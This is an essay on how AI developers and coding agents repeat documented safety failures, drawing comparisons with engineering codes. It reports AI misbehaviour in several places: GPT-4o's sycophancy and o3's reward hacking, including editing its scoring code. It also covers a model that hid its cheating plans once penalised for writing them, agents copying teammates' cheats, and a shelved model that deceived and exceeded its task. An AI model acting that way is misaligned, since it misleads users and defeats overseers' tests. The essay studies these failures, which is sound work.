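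### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or useful. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested for it by giving models a question and a short biography of the person asking, who might be described as liberal or conservative. The largest models tended to give the answer that person would agree with.

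*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined why AI assistants flatter users. Developers commonly train an assistant on people's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers found that people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched their views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on human approval can therefore teach a model to flatter.

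In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training models on examples in which the correct answer did not depend on the user's opinion. By the end of 2023, the field had a documented cause of sycophancy, a way to measure it and a way to reduce it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began releasing it on a Thursday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and started restoring the old version on Monday.

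OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. ChatGPT's models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

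Before release, the new model did well in automatic tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. Managers gave more weight to the good results than to these vague doubts and released the model, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

Staff at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were working on related problems. But the company had not added a test for sycophancy to the checks that a model must pass before release.

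OpenAI also added users' approval, an unreliable measure, to the training and then relied on it as evidence that the training had worked. Its release team had the rule against sycophancy but did not apply the reasoning behind it. Anyone who had understood the 2023 finding would have expected a sycophantic model to do well in that trial and would have given more weight to the testers.

This case does not fit neatly under any of the four causes. The lesson was not lost, because people at the company were working on it, and it had at least a partial remedy. The case somewhat resembles an override, since managers went ahead despite a warning, but the warning did not identify the danger. The closest match may be "not known to the builders", though only in the sense that the people approving the update did not know it was sycophantic. Researchers at the same company could have built a test to detect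 this.

### Whether the new launch rule held

OpenAI promised to prevent a repeat by changing how it approves models. Until then, it had used tests for problems such as deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It said that from May 2025 it would treat these problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good.

The rule was tested about 17 months later. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

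OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model promised a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that news of the cancellation came out a day before the company's annual developer conference. If OpenAI had forgotten the GPT-4o episode, or had only pretended to learn from it, it would probably have released the model.

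This is real evidence against forgetting, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI shelved the model because of the 2025 rule. The company had more recent reasons for caution. During a test in July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that rival companies might agree on a voluntary pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects his remark to resignations and public warnings by former researchers. OpenAI might therefore have shelved the model even if it had never withdrawn the GPT-4o update.

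The drug companies that Haunschild's team studied were careful after a serious error and relaxed as the public lost interest. OpenAI made its decision while people were still alarmed, so staying careful will be harder after a few quiet years, when some of the managers will not remember either episode. But the company's safeguards no longer depend only on memory. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes standing tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A test that runs before every launch can catch a problem that none of the people involved have seen before.

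### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means that a model scores well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known early example, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent collecting points would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

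Researchers tried to make sure that people would remember such cases, and reward hacking became one of the most publicized lessons in AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had already listed it among the main problems of AI safety. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of examples, which grew to dozens of entries.

The failures continued anyway. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had tried to game the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks. In some cases it altered the code that measured its performance. o3 did this even though it could evidently state the rule it was breaking. When METR asked whether such cheating matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

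Training against the behaviour can also hide it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that often wrote out its plan to cheat before cheating. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it stopped writing them down but kept cheating.

By 2026, researchers were asking whether training teaches models to pursue high scores in general, rather than just particular tricks for getting them. Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), using versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the system grading it favored one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behavior it chose. Versions from later in training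 were more likely to choose the one the grader favored.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. A trick that works in only one training task is rewarded only when that task comes up, whereas a habit of working out what the grader wants is rewarded in nearly all of them. The framework therefore predicts that if developers use more varied tasks without adding computing power, training will favour the general habit. This prediction still needs to be tested in experiments. If it is right, varying the tasks, which is an obvious way to discourage narrow tricks, could worsen the deeper problem of models learning to work out what the grader wants.

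Reward hacking as a whole is therefore an unsolved problem, and it would be a mistake to count each new case as a forgotten lesson. Of the four causes, "without a remedy" fits, because developers know well why reward hacking happens but have no dependable way to build a capable general agent that doesn't do it.

Many individual loopholes can be fixed. The boat's trainers could have rewarded progress along the course. If a coding agent can edit the tests that grade it, its developers can put the tests out of its reach, which has been standard advice for years. A team that leaves such a loophole open today has either missed a lesson or ignored it. The GPT-4o update is a similar case, and can be seen as reward hacking with users' thumbs-up ratings as the score. Nobody knew how to remove the problem completely, but OpenAI could have tested for it.

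### Supervisors who stop watching

Some AI companies have had to relearn a lesson from outside AI. By the 1990s, psychologists who studied autopilots had shown that people who supervise a reliable machine gradually stop paying attention and may be unable to take over in time when it fails.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines two fatal crashes in light of this research. In May 2016 a Tesla driving on Autopilot in Florida failed to detect a lorry's white side against the sky. The driver could have braked at any time but did not. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, named overreliance on automation among the causes. It also found that Tesla's method of checking the driver's attention, by monitoring movements of the steering wheel, was not effective.

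In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber had anticipated inattentive operators, and managers could review operators' behavior behind the wheel, but "they rarely did so". The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture.

Tesla's safeguard was based on the right lesson but was too weak, and it is unclear whether the company knew this before the crash. Uber neglected a workable safeguard even though its managers plainly knew what it was for, which is close to an override. Raji and Dobbe argue more generally that researchers concentrate on flaws in a system's design, but that many accidents come from the way people build, test and supervise it. A list of technical problems such as reward hacking would not have helped Uber, whose managers needed to watch the recordings.

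### Departures and disbanded teams

These cases show little sign that companies forgot a lesson because the people who knew it had left. That could change, because AI companies have lost many safety specialists.

OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had gone, leaving about 16 out of 30. That October the company disbanded another team, which had advised it on its readiness for advanced AI. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March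 2023, weeks after Sydney's outbursts, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

Disbanding a team does not necessarily destroy its knowledge. Some of OpenAI's researchers moved to other teams in the company. Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, so the field kept his experience even though OpenAI lost it. Departures can also spread a lesson, if the people who leave teach it to a company that lacked it. Departures do the most harm to knowledge about a company's own systems, such as why somebody retired a set of instructions. That knowledge is of no use elsewhere, and someone who has joined a rival may not be free to discuss it.

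Overall turnover among AI staff does not look extreme. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11% of its recruits a year (1 − √0.80) and OpenAI about 18% (1 − √0.67). The share of newcomers at Anthropic depends much more on its rapid hiring than on these departures.

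Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for safety staff alone, or for how much experience the people who left had. Without that information, as with the paramedics, we can't tell much about forgetting from a count of resignations. Sudden growth in safety work can also lower the average level of experience. If the resources that OpenAI moved towards safety in August 2026 included people from other teams, some of them will have been new to the subject, however long they had worked at the company.

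### What researchers cite

The reference lists of research papers indicate how far back researchers look. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined the references in about 71,500 papers on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 62% of the works cited were no more than five years old, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of cited work rose from 1990 until 2014 and then began to fall.

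Growth in the literature could explain much of this. Suppose the literature grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and authors choose their references at random from everything already published. Then 1 − e^(−5 × 0.2), or 63%, of the references would be from the last five years, and e^(−10 × 0.2), or 14%, would be more than ten years old. These shares are close to the ones Singh and colleagues found, even though authors in this example have no preference for recent work.

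Two later studies disagree about how much of the fall in the age of citations is due to growth in the number of papers. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 papers from 15 fields and found that the average age of a reference in AI fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. It found the same trend in every branch of AI it examined, and attributes it to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge, not to any special forgetfulness among language researchers. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle and colleagues, 2024) examined about 240 million papers and found a smaller fall, of 12.8% from the peak in language technology and 5.5% in machine learning. The decline remained after adjusting for the growing number of papers, so growth is probably not the whole explanation.

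Even a real preference for recent work would be weak evidence that researchers are forgetting safety lessons. An author who doesn't cite the boat race may have learned about reward hacking from a newer paper that explains it better. Researchers can also stop using old papers because the methods in them no longer work. The GPT-4o update suggests that the age of the literature is not the main obstacle, since the papers that could have warned OpenAI were less than three years old.

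## What new builders and coding agents get wrong

The people who approved the GPT-4o update had colleagues who understood sycophancy, but someone like the shop owner with the booking site can rely only on the AI agent. Researchers have examined what agents build for such people and how often agents fail to apply safety lessons they can recite.

### Flaws in vibe-coded applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for software with traces of two popular agents, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept a project only if an agent had made the first commit (a saved set of changes), made at least 90% of all commits, and written at least 90% of the code. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of them for the web. The median project took just over eight days from first commit to last, which gave little time for review.

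The researchers picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were live. Two AI auditing tools examined each one, using two sets of security instructions. Another agent and then two of the researchers checked whether an attacker could exploit each reported flaw, and they confirmed 1,186. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and those had a median of six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. Broken access control, which lets people see or change things they have no right to, affected 64% of the applications, and injection flaws affected 54%.

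These figures are alarming, but Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable applications written by people. Four audits would probably find problems in many small websites that beginners wrote by hand. They also sampled only open-source projects. So we know that vibe-coded software often repeats documented failures, but we don't know whether it does so more often than software written by inexperienced programmers.

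### Three defects and four causes

Two of the researchers read the code, history and comments behind each flaw to work out how it arose. They sorted the flaws into three groups, which roughly match three of the four causes of a repeated failure.

| Defect | Share of flaws | What happened | Closest cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 13.5% | The agent dropped a security task or applied it to only part of the program | Lost |
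| Objective | 23.1% | The agent put a working demo or a quick repair ahead of security | Overridden |
| Knowledge | 63.4% | Agent and user missed a requirement, or got it wrong | Not known to the builders |

The memory defects fit well. In one application, the agent added a check on who was calling the program but left 11 older entry points open. In another, a comment in the login code said to add password verification later and "For now, just log them in." The application went live without anyone acting on that reminder. In Ariane's guidance software, by contrast, the source code didn't mention why a check was missing.

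The objective defects are harder to classify. One agent stored login tokens in the browser using Base64, the reversible encoding that several of the Bonn freelancers had relied on, and noted in a comment that this was insecure and for a demo. This looks like an override by the agent, but the user, who could have stopped the launch, may never have read the comment or known about the danger.

Most of the knowledge defects, and 55.5% of all the flaws, came from failing to follow what Deng's team calls hidden security rules. These are requirements the user never mentioned, such as hashing passwords or checking permissions on the server. Nearly all of the flaws in the study, and perhaps all, had a remedy.

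The researchers inferred these causes from what the projects left behind. A missing check looks the same whether the agent lacked the knowledge or had it and didn't use it, so the 63.4% may include many cases where the agent had the knowledge. The team's second experiment helps separate the two.

### What a reminder changes

Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to do the same job again. They tested each flaw three times in each of eight set-ups, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Each of the other seven set-ups changed one thing about the baseline. The table gives the share of runs in which the flaw came back.

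| Set-up | All flaws | Memory | Objective | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 25.7% | 19.6% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Asked for code "ready for production" | 11.0% | 7.8% | 17.4% | 7.8% |
| Gave the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 17.6% | 31.9% | 21.1% |
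| Stronger model | 26.2% | 23.5% | 29.0% | 25.6% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 39.2% | 55.1% | 42.2% |

The agent had already made each of these mistakes once, so the percentages are a poor guide to its performance on ordinary tasks. Differences of two or three points could also be due to chance. But asking for production-ready code cut the overall rate by more than half, and the rate for hidden security rules fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The phrase "production-ready" contains no information about security, so the agent must already have had much of the knowledge and used it only when the request suggested that the code mattered, like the Bonn students who understood hashing but did not use it unprompted.

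Detailed technical instructions made the agents' software much less secure. Based on the agents' working notes, Deng's team thinks the agents followed these instructions more literally and used less judgement. A user who copies an expert-sounding prompt from the internet may therefore get less secure software than one who asks plainly.

In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and still delivered insecure code, often with a warning or a recommendation instead of a fix. A professional might act on such a warning, but a shop owner probably can't judge it, and the application appears to work.

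### Whether newer models do better

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set agents harder tasks. They collected 186 features from open-source Python projects in which a human programmer had introduced a security flaw that somebody later fixed. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again, without naming the flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, wrote working features most often, in 57% of its attempts, but only 11.8% of its attempts were both working and secure.

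One task was to write a password check for Django, a popular tool for building websites. The agent's version worked, but it returned immediately for accounts without a usable password, so an attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames existed.

In this experiment, telling the agents which type of flaw to avoid raised the secure share to only 15.1%. They had already received a general reminder about security, so inattention was probably not the main problem. An agent can correctly state that response times leak information and still fail to identify where that will happen in a program of 200,000 lines.

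Zhao's team chose tasks that people had got wrong, so the human programmers behind these features would all have scored zero. The test therefore can't show that agents are less careful than people, but it can compare models. Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents, runs an extended version with 200 tasks. The first row below comes from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and uses the same pairing that wrote the most working code for Zhao's team. The other rows are among the best results at the time.

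| Date | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| April 2026 | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| September 2026 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |

The September results come from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). This table comes close to comparing successive cohorts of coding agents, a comparison that is missing for web programmers. Later models repeat fewer of the old mistakes, which is the opposite of forgetting, but 57% of Fable 5.1's working solutions still contained the flaw.

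Part of the gain may come from the software around the model. Endor Labs found that an earlier model, Fable 5, produced secure code 29% of the time in Cursor and about 20% in Claude Code. Newer models may also have seen the published fixes in training. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) explains that Endor Labs counts recovering a known fix as cheating and removes confirmed cases from the score. Endor Labs confirmed 17 such cases for Fable 5.1, whose score Compagna gives as 36.9% rather than 37.4%. It confirmed none for GPT-6 Astra, and the secure share for OpenAI's models in Codex still rose by 14 points in one generation, so remembering fixes is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

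When a coding agent remembers a fix, a test that uses the same bug is a poor measure of its reasoning. But remembering the fix is useful to a company that wants to avoid a documented failure, because the agent has kept the lesson for that case. The agent may still fail on code that nobody has repaired before.

### Why one lesson carried over and another did not

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, reports almost no improvement in the security of AI-written code. For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), it asked models to complete 80 functions that a programmer could write safely or unsafely, then scanned the results automatically. The code was secure 55% of the time, about the same as two years earlier. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average at 56% in July, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest at 68%.

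Endor Labs tests agents that can explore a whole project and tells them to follow good security practice, while Veracode tests models on their own and does not mention security. Both companies' results could be right if models have become better at writing secure code when asked but not much better at doing it unasked. That would also fit the replay experiment.

Veracode's average combines very different results for different vulnerabilities. In the spring tests, models avoided SQL injection 82% of the time but cross-site scripting only 15% of the time.

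Veracode's explanation is that a model can avoid SQL injection by recognising a familiar pattern, but to prevent cross-site scripting it has to follow a visitor's text through several functions and files. This makes sense for whole applications but is less convincing for Veracode's own tasks, each of which asked for a single function. Veracode also blames old, insecure code in the training data, and gives the example of SQL queries built by joining strings. That can't explain the contrast, because models mostly avoid SQL injection. It might help explain the results for Java, where only 29% of the code passed and models often failed even the SQL tasks.

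A difference between the remedies seems to explain this better. A parameterised query looks much the same in every program, and the programmer writes it at the point where the danger arises. A model that has learned the usual modern way to query a database has also learned the protection.

Cross-site scripting has no single fix like that. How to neutralise a visitor's text depends on whether it will appear in a paragraph, a link or a script. Many web frameworks do this automatically, so much good example code contains no visible protection. A model that imitates this code outside the framework omits the protection, much as Boeing took the idea for MCAS from the tanker but omitted the tanker's second sensor.

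The 15% figure may also be too low as a measure of real danger, because a scanner that checks only one function may report a flaw that the surrounding framework would have prevented. Running the same tasks inside a complete application would show how much of the gap is real.

### Old flaws in new connectors

Security researchers have documented AI tool connectors with the old errors that 0x4d44 complained about. A team at the internet company Akamai used an AI-assisted tool to review about 300 official connectors, which developers call MCP servers, and disclosed serious flaws in three of them.

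The connector for Apache Doris, a database system, verified users, gave them clearance levels and inspected their queries. But it did not check the database name, which it pasted in front of the query, so an attacker could put SQL commands there. The builders plainly knew about SQL injection but missed one of the places where they needed to guard against it, as the agents in Deng's study did when they protected new entry points and left old ones open. Apache issued a fix about a month after Akamai reported the problem.

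The connector for Apache Pinot, another database, could accept queries over a network without verifying who sent them. It checked only that a query began with the word SELECT. StarTree, which makes the connector, added a login option two weeks after Akamai first contacted it. Alibaba's connector let anyone who could reach it search for information about the structure of a customer's database. Alibaba took eight days to decide not to fix this. From then on, Alibaba was overriding the safety lesson, or at least disagreeing that the flaw mattered, so remembering the lesson better would not have helped.

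Akamai calls the three examples representative of a broader problem. Its review shows that old errors appear in official, widely used connectors, but it does not establish how common they are, because Akamai does not say how many of the 300 servers were sound.

Tenable's *AI Security*, written by another security vendor, suggests why developers skip these checks. They seem to assume that only the AI model will use the connector, and that it will use it sensibly. But an attacker can often send requests to the connector directly. Programs should check input because they can't control who sends it, and putting a model in the middle doesn't change that. Developers who learned the rule as one about web forms could easily miss this.

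*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who build software on existing models and a survey of another 86. The developers were generally well aware of failures such as data leaks and biased output, but often did too little about them while preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of clear policy and guidance. People who agree to an hour's interview about AI failures are probably more alert to them than most, so the typical developer may know and do less about them.

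### How cheating passes between agents

Newcomers can pick up bad habits from colleagues. Coding agents could too, since they increasingly work in groups and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Each had instructions not to special-case the tests and to report a task it could not complete. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

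When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat and marked it as rejected, 34% of the agents who then saw the code cheated.

An agent that copies a cheat may be taking it as permission or as a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Telling lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, although they had no example to copy. But agents also copied rejected cheats, which showed them a way to pass.

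Vaid's agents abandoned a rule after one example, even though the rule was still written in their instructions. Staff at a company might take years of exceptions to do the same.

Warnings worked best when they came early. With a warning from an honest agent, the cheating rate was 20% if the record did not label the cheat as accepted, but 82% after the system had accepted it. This suggests that an organisation should check agents' work before other agents can see it, because a correction is less effective once they have seen a cheat succeed.

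The habit did not spread everywhere. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, barely above the 32% for agents whose predecessors had not seen a cheat. A new agent seems to pick up little of its predecessor's habit unless it can still see the example of cheating.

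Vaid's experiments tested cheating on faulty tests, not insecure code, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. But a shared codebase is also a record that later agents read. If they treat insecure code in it as an accepted example, one lapse could spread through a project long after the agent that made it has finished.

### Agents that find old flaws

The evidence so far concerns agents that write code, but agents may be much more valuable for helping engineers remember past safety lessons. A model has been trained on more accident reports, security guides and bug fixes than any engineer could read. It can check a program against them whenever someone asks, without the boredom a human reviewer would feel after a thousand files.

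Deng's method supports this. One of the two auditing tools was Claude Code, which had also written many of the applications. When the researchers tested the method on Juice Shop, an application with a long list of known flaws, it found 95.7% of them. An agent can therefore build a flaw into one program and recognise the same kind of flaw in another, depending largely on what somebody asked it to do.

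AI tools have also found serious flaws that people had left in place. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP rushed out fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* reported that the flaws affected about 70% of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that advanced AI had found them before attackers did.

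But forgetting does not seem to have been the main problem. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug long before it became public. They may have judged it less serious than it was, or lacked the time to fix it. Either way, AI made a known bug hard to ignore rather than recovering lost knowledge. *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox* (Sandle, 2026) argues that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them.

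Checking the reports also takes work. After merging duplicates, Deng's team had 2,125 suspected flaws, and it rejected 44% of them after checking. Haynes gives an idea of what it costs to review code that agents write. Fable 5.1's run on the Endor Labs test cost $672 and produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. A reviewer would have to read all 156 to find the secure ones. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, that comes to $7,800. AI reviewers could reduce this cost, but someone would still have to decide when to trust them.

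### Who will check the work

Companies have usually trained their reviewers by having junior engineers write routine code and seniors correct it. Agents now do much of that routine work. A junior engineer who approves an agent's code without struggling through the problem may get less of the practice that builds judgement, and in the ambulance study, experience faded without use. But a junior who asks an agent to explain every correction can get more explanation than most offices can offer.

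In the cohort model, a company that hires fewer juniors dilutes its experience more slowly, so it might look safer for several years. But its experienced reviewers will eventually leave, and it will have trained fewer people to replace them.

Audits of agent-written software test the programs and not the people who approve them, so they can't measure this loss. Researchers could measure it by following two groups of new engineers for a year, one that relies on agents and one that writes most of its own code, and then asking both to find the flaws in an unfamiliar program without help.

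## Lessons kept in codes and standards

Companies that train fewer reviewers will depend more on written lessons. A written lesson is strongest when it is a rule that an authority enforces. Builders have to follow the building code even if they have never heard of the disaster that led to it.

### From a collapse to a rule

After a failure, investigators find the cause, experts draft a rule, an authority adopts it, inspectors enforce it, and later committees revise it. The early stages can go quickly when a government is alarmed, as they did in Britain after the Milford Haven and West Gate box girder bridges fell in 1970.

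That December the government appointed the Merrison Committee to examine how engineers designed and built such bridges. As *Merrison revolutionised design after 1970 UK box girder collapses* (2018) explains, engineers had often applied old codes without checking that the codes still worked for such large, slender structures. The committee began with rules for appraising designs, and officials applied these to existing bridges before the new design rules were ready. According to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, the government had partly closed 42 bridges and delayed the construction of 61 others by July 1971, although the minister responsible called the risk slight.

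The rules were expensive and met resistance. Hansard (1972) mentions newspaper articles that questioned the rules' validity, and two months later a member of Parliament asked what would be left of the economic case for box girders. The government kept the rules, and Hansard records that by that December 56 bridges were fully open and 19 still had traffic restrictions until engineers could strengthen them. The final report followed in February 1973, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers. It covered workmanship as well as design, which mattered because stresses left by welding had helped to cause the failures.

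British rules had no force abroad. Another box girder bridge collapsed near Koblenz, in Germany, in November 1971, killing 12 people.

### What Florida's building code achieved

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in Florida in 1992 and damaged about four times as many, according to The Journalist's Resource. This was partly because builders had become careless and inspectors lax over the previous twenty years, according to *Building for Disaster* in The Regulatory Review. Florida responded by replacing all its local building codes with a single statewide code designed for high winds, which applied to houses built from about 2002.

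Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, measured the code's effect using ten years of insurance payments, during which seven hurricanes hit the state. Houses built to the new code suffered 53% less damage than older ones, and their owners were less likely to file a claim. Together these effects cut losses by 72%. The researchers estimated that each extra dollar spent on construction saved about $6 in damage, though the figure ranged from $2.67 to $7.93 depending on the sample.

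*Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?* (Wolf and Takeuchi, 2026) compared houses built just before and just after the code took effect, a method called regression discontinuity. Such houses should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden drop in damage among those built after that date is probably due to the code. Wolf and Takeuchi counted a house as damaged if aerial or satellite images taken after Hurricane Irma in 2017 showed a blue tarpaulin on its roof, or if its owner got a roofing permit within a year of the storm. Their data covered more than a million homes in eight counties, according to PreventionWeb.

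In the counties that had used the Standard Building Code, Irma damaged 6.8% of the houses built in the three years before the change and 4.0% of those built in the four years after it. Some of that drop of about 41% could reflect differences in location or gradual improvements in construction. After allowing for such differences, Wolf and Takeuchi estimated that the new code made damage about 22% less likely. In Lee County, where they had more detailed images, it reduced the average area of damaged roof by 27%, counting undamaged houses as zero.

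The estimates of 72% and 22% can both be right, because the first measures insurers' payments over many storms and the second measures how often one storm visibly damaged a roof. A code could greatly reduce the cost of damage without preventing every loose tile. The lower figure is the safer guide to how often the code prevents damage altogether. It is still impressive for a rule that was 15 years old when the storm came, since many of the people building houses by then would never have dealt with Andrew in their work.

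Later revisions helped too. In the storms of 2004, roof coverings and the panels under the eaves still failed often in new homes, according to a survey for the Florida Building Commission. A later rule required builders to seal the roof deck, so that rain stays out if the wind strips off the shingles. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, federal researchers compared neighbouring older homes and found that those with recent roofs had survived better. WUSF (2024) reported that some homes from the 1970s even did better than homes built after 2002, because their new roofs had sealed decks. The rule reached old houses when their roofs were replaced.

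Wolf and Takeuchi found that the 2004 edition of the code reduced damage further, but that the 2007 and 2010 editions had little additional effect. By then only about 2% of new houses were being damaged, so there was less damage left to prevent.

Some building rules fail. Dehring and Halek report in *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?* that houses built under federal guidelines for the Florida coast suffered more damage than houses built earlier. A rule can therefore preserve a mistake as well as a lesson, and nobody will notice the mistake unless someone measures the results.

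Rules also help with the problem of incentives that Upwind described. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* examined the wildfire codes that California introduced after a deadly 1991 fire in Oakland. People tend to spend too little on protection, partly because they are short-sighted and partly because some of the benefit goes to others. The codes made houses much more likely to survive a fire and protected the houses next door. A code can therefore make builders take precautions even if they know the danger and would rather ignore it.

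However, political support for strict codes can fade as people forget the disasters behind them, so even a successful code needs defenders who know why it exists. Simmons and his co-authors warned in 2017 that support could fade this way, when people were already trying to weaken Florida's code because of its cost.

### DO-178C and the right requirements

A house inspector can see whether a roof deck is sealed, but nobody can judge a large program by looking at it. Aviation authorities therefore rely on a standard for how companies develop and check software. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2012 and mostly consists of supplements to the 1992 version, DO-178B.

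The standard has five levels, based on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the number of objectives that DO-178B set for each level. The last column gives the highest acceptable probability of such a failure, taken from separate guidance on aircraft safety.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Probability per flight hour |
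| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 1 in a billion |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | 57 | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | 28 | No figure given |
| E | No effect | None | No figure given |

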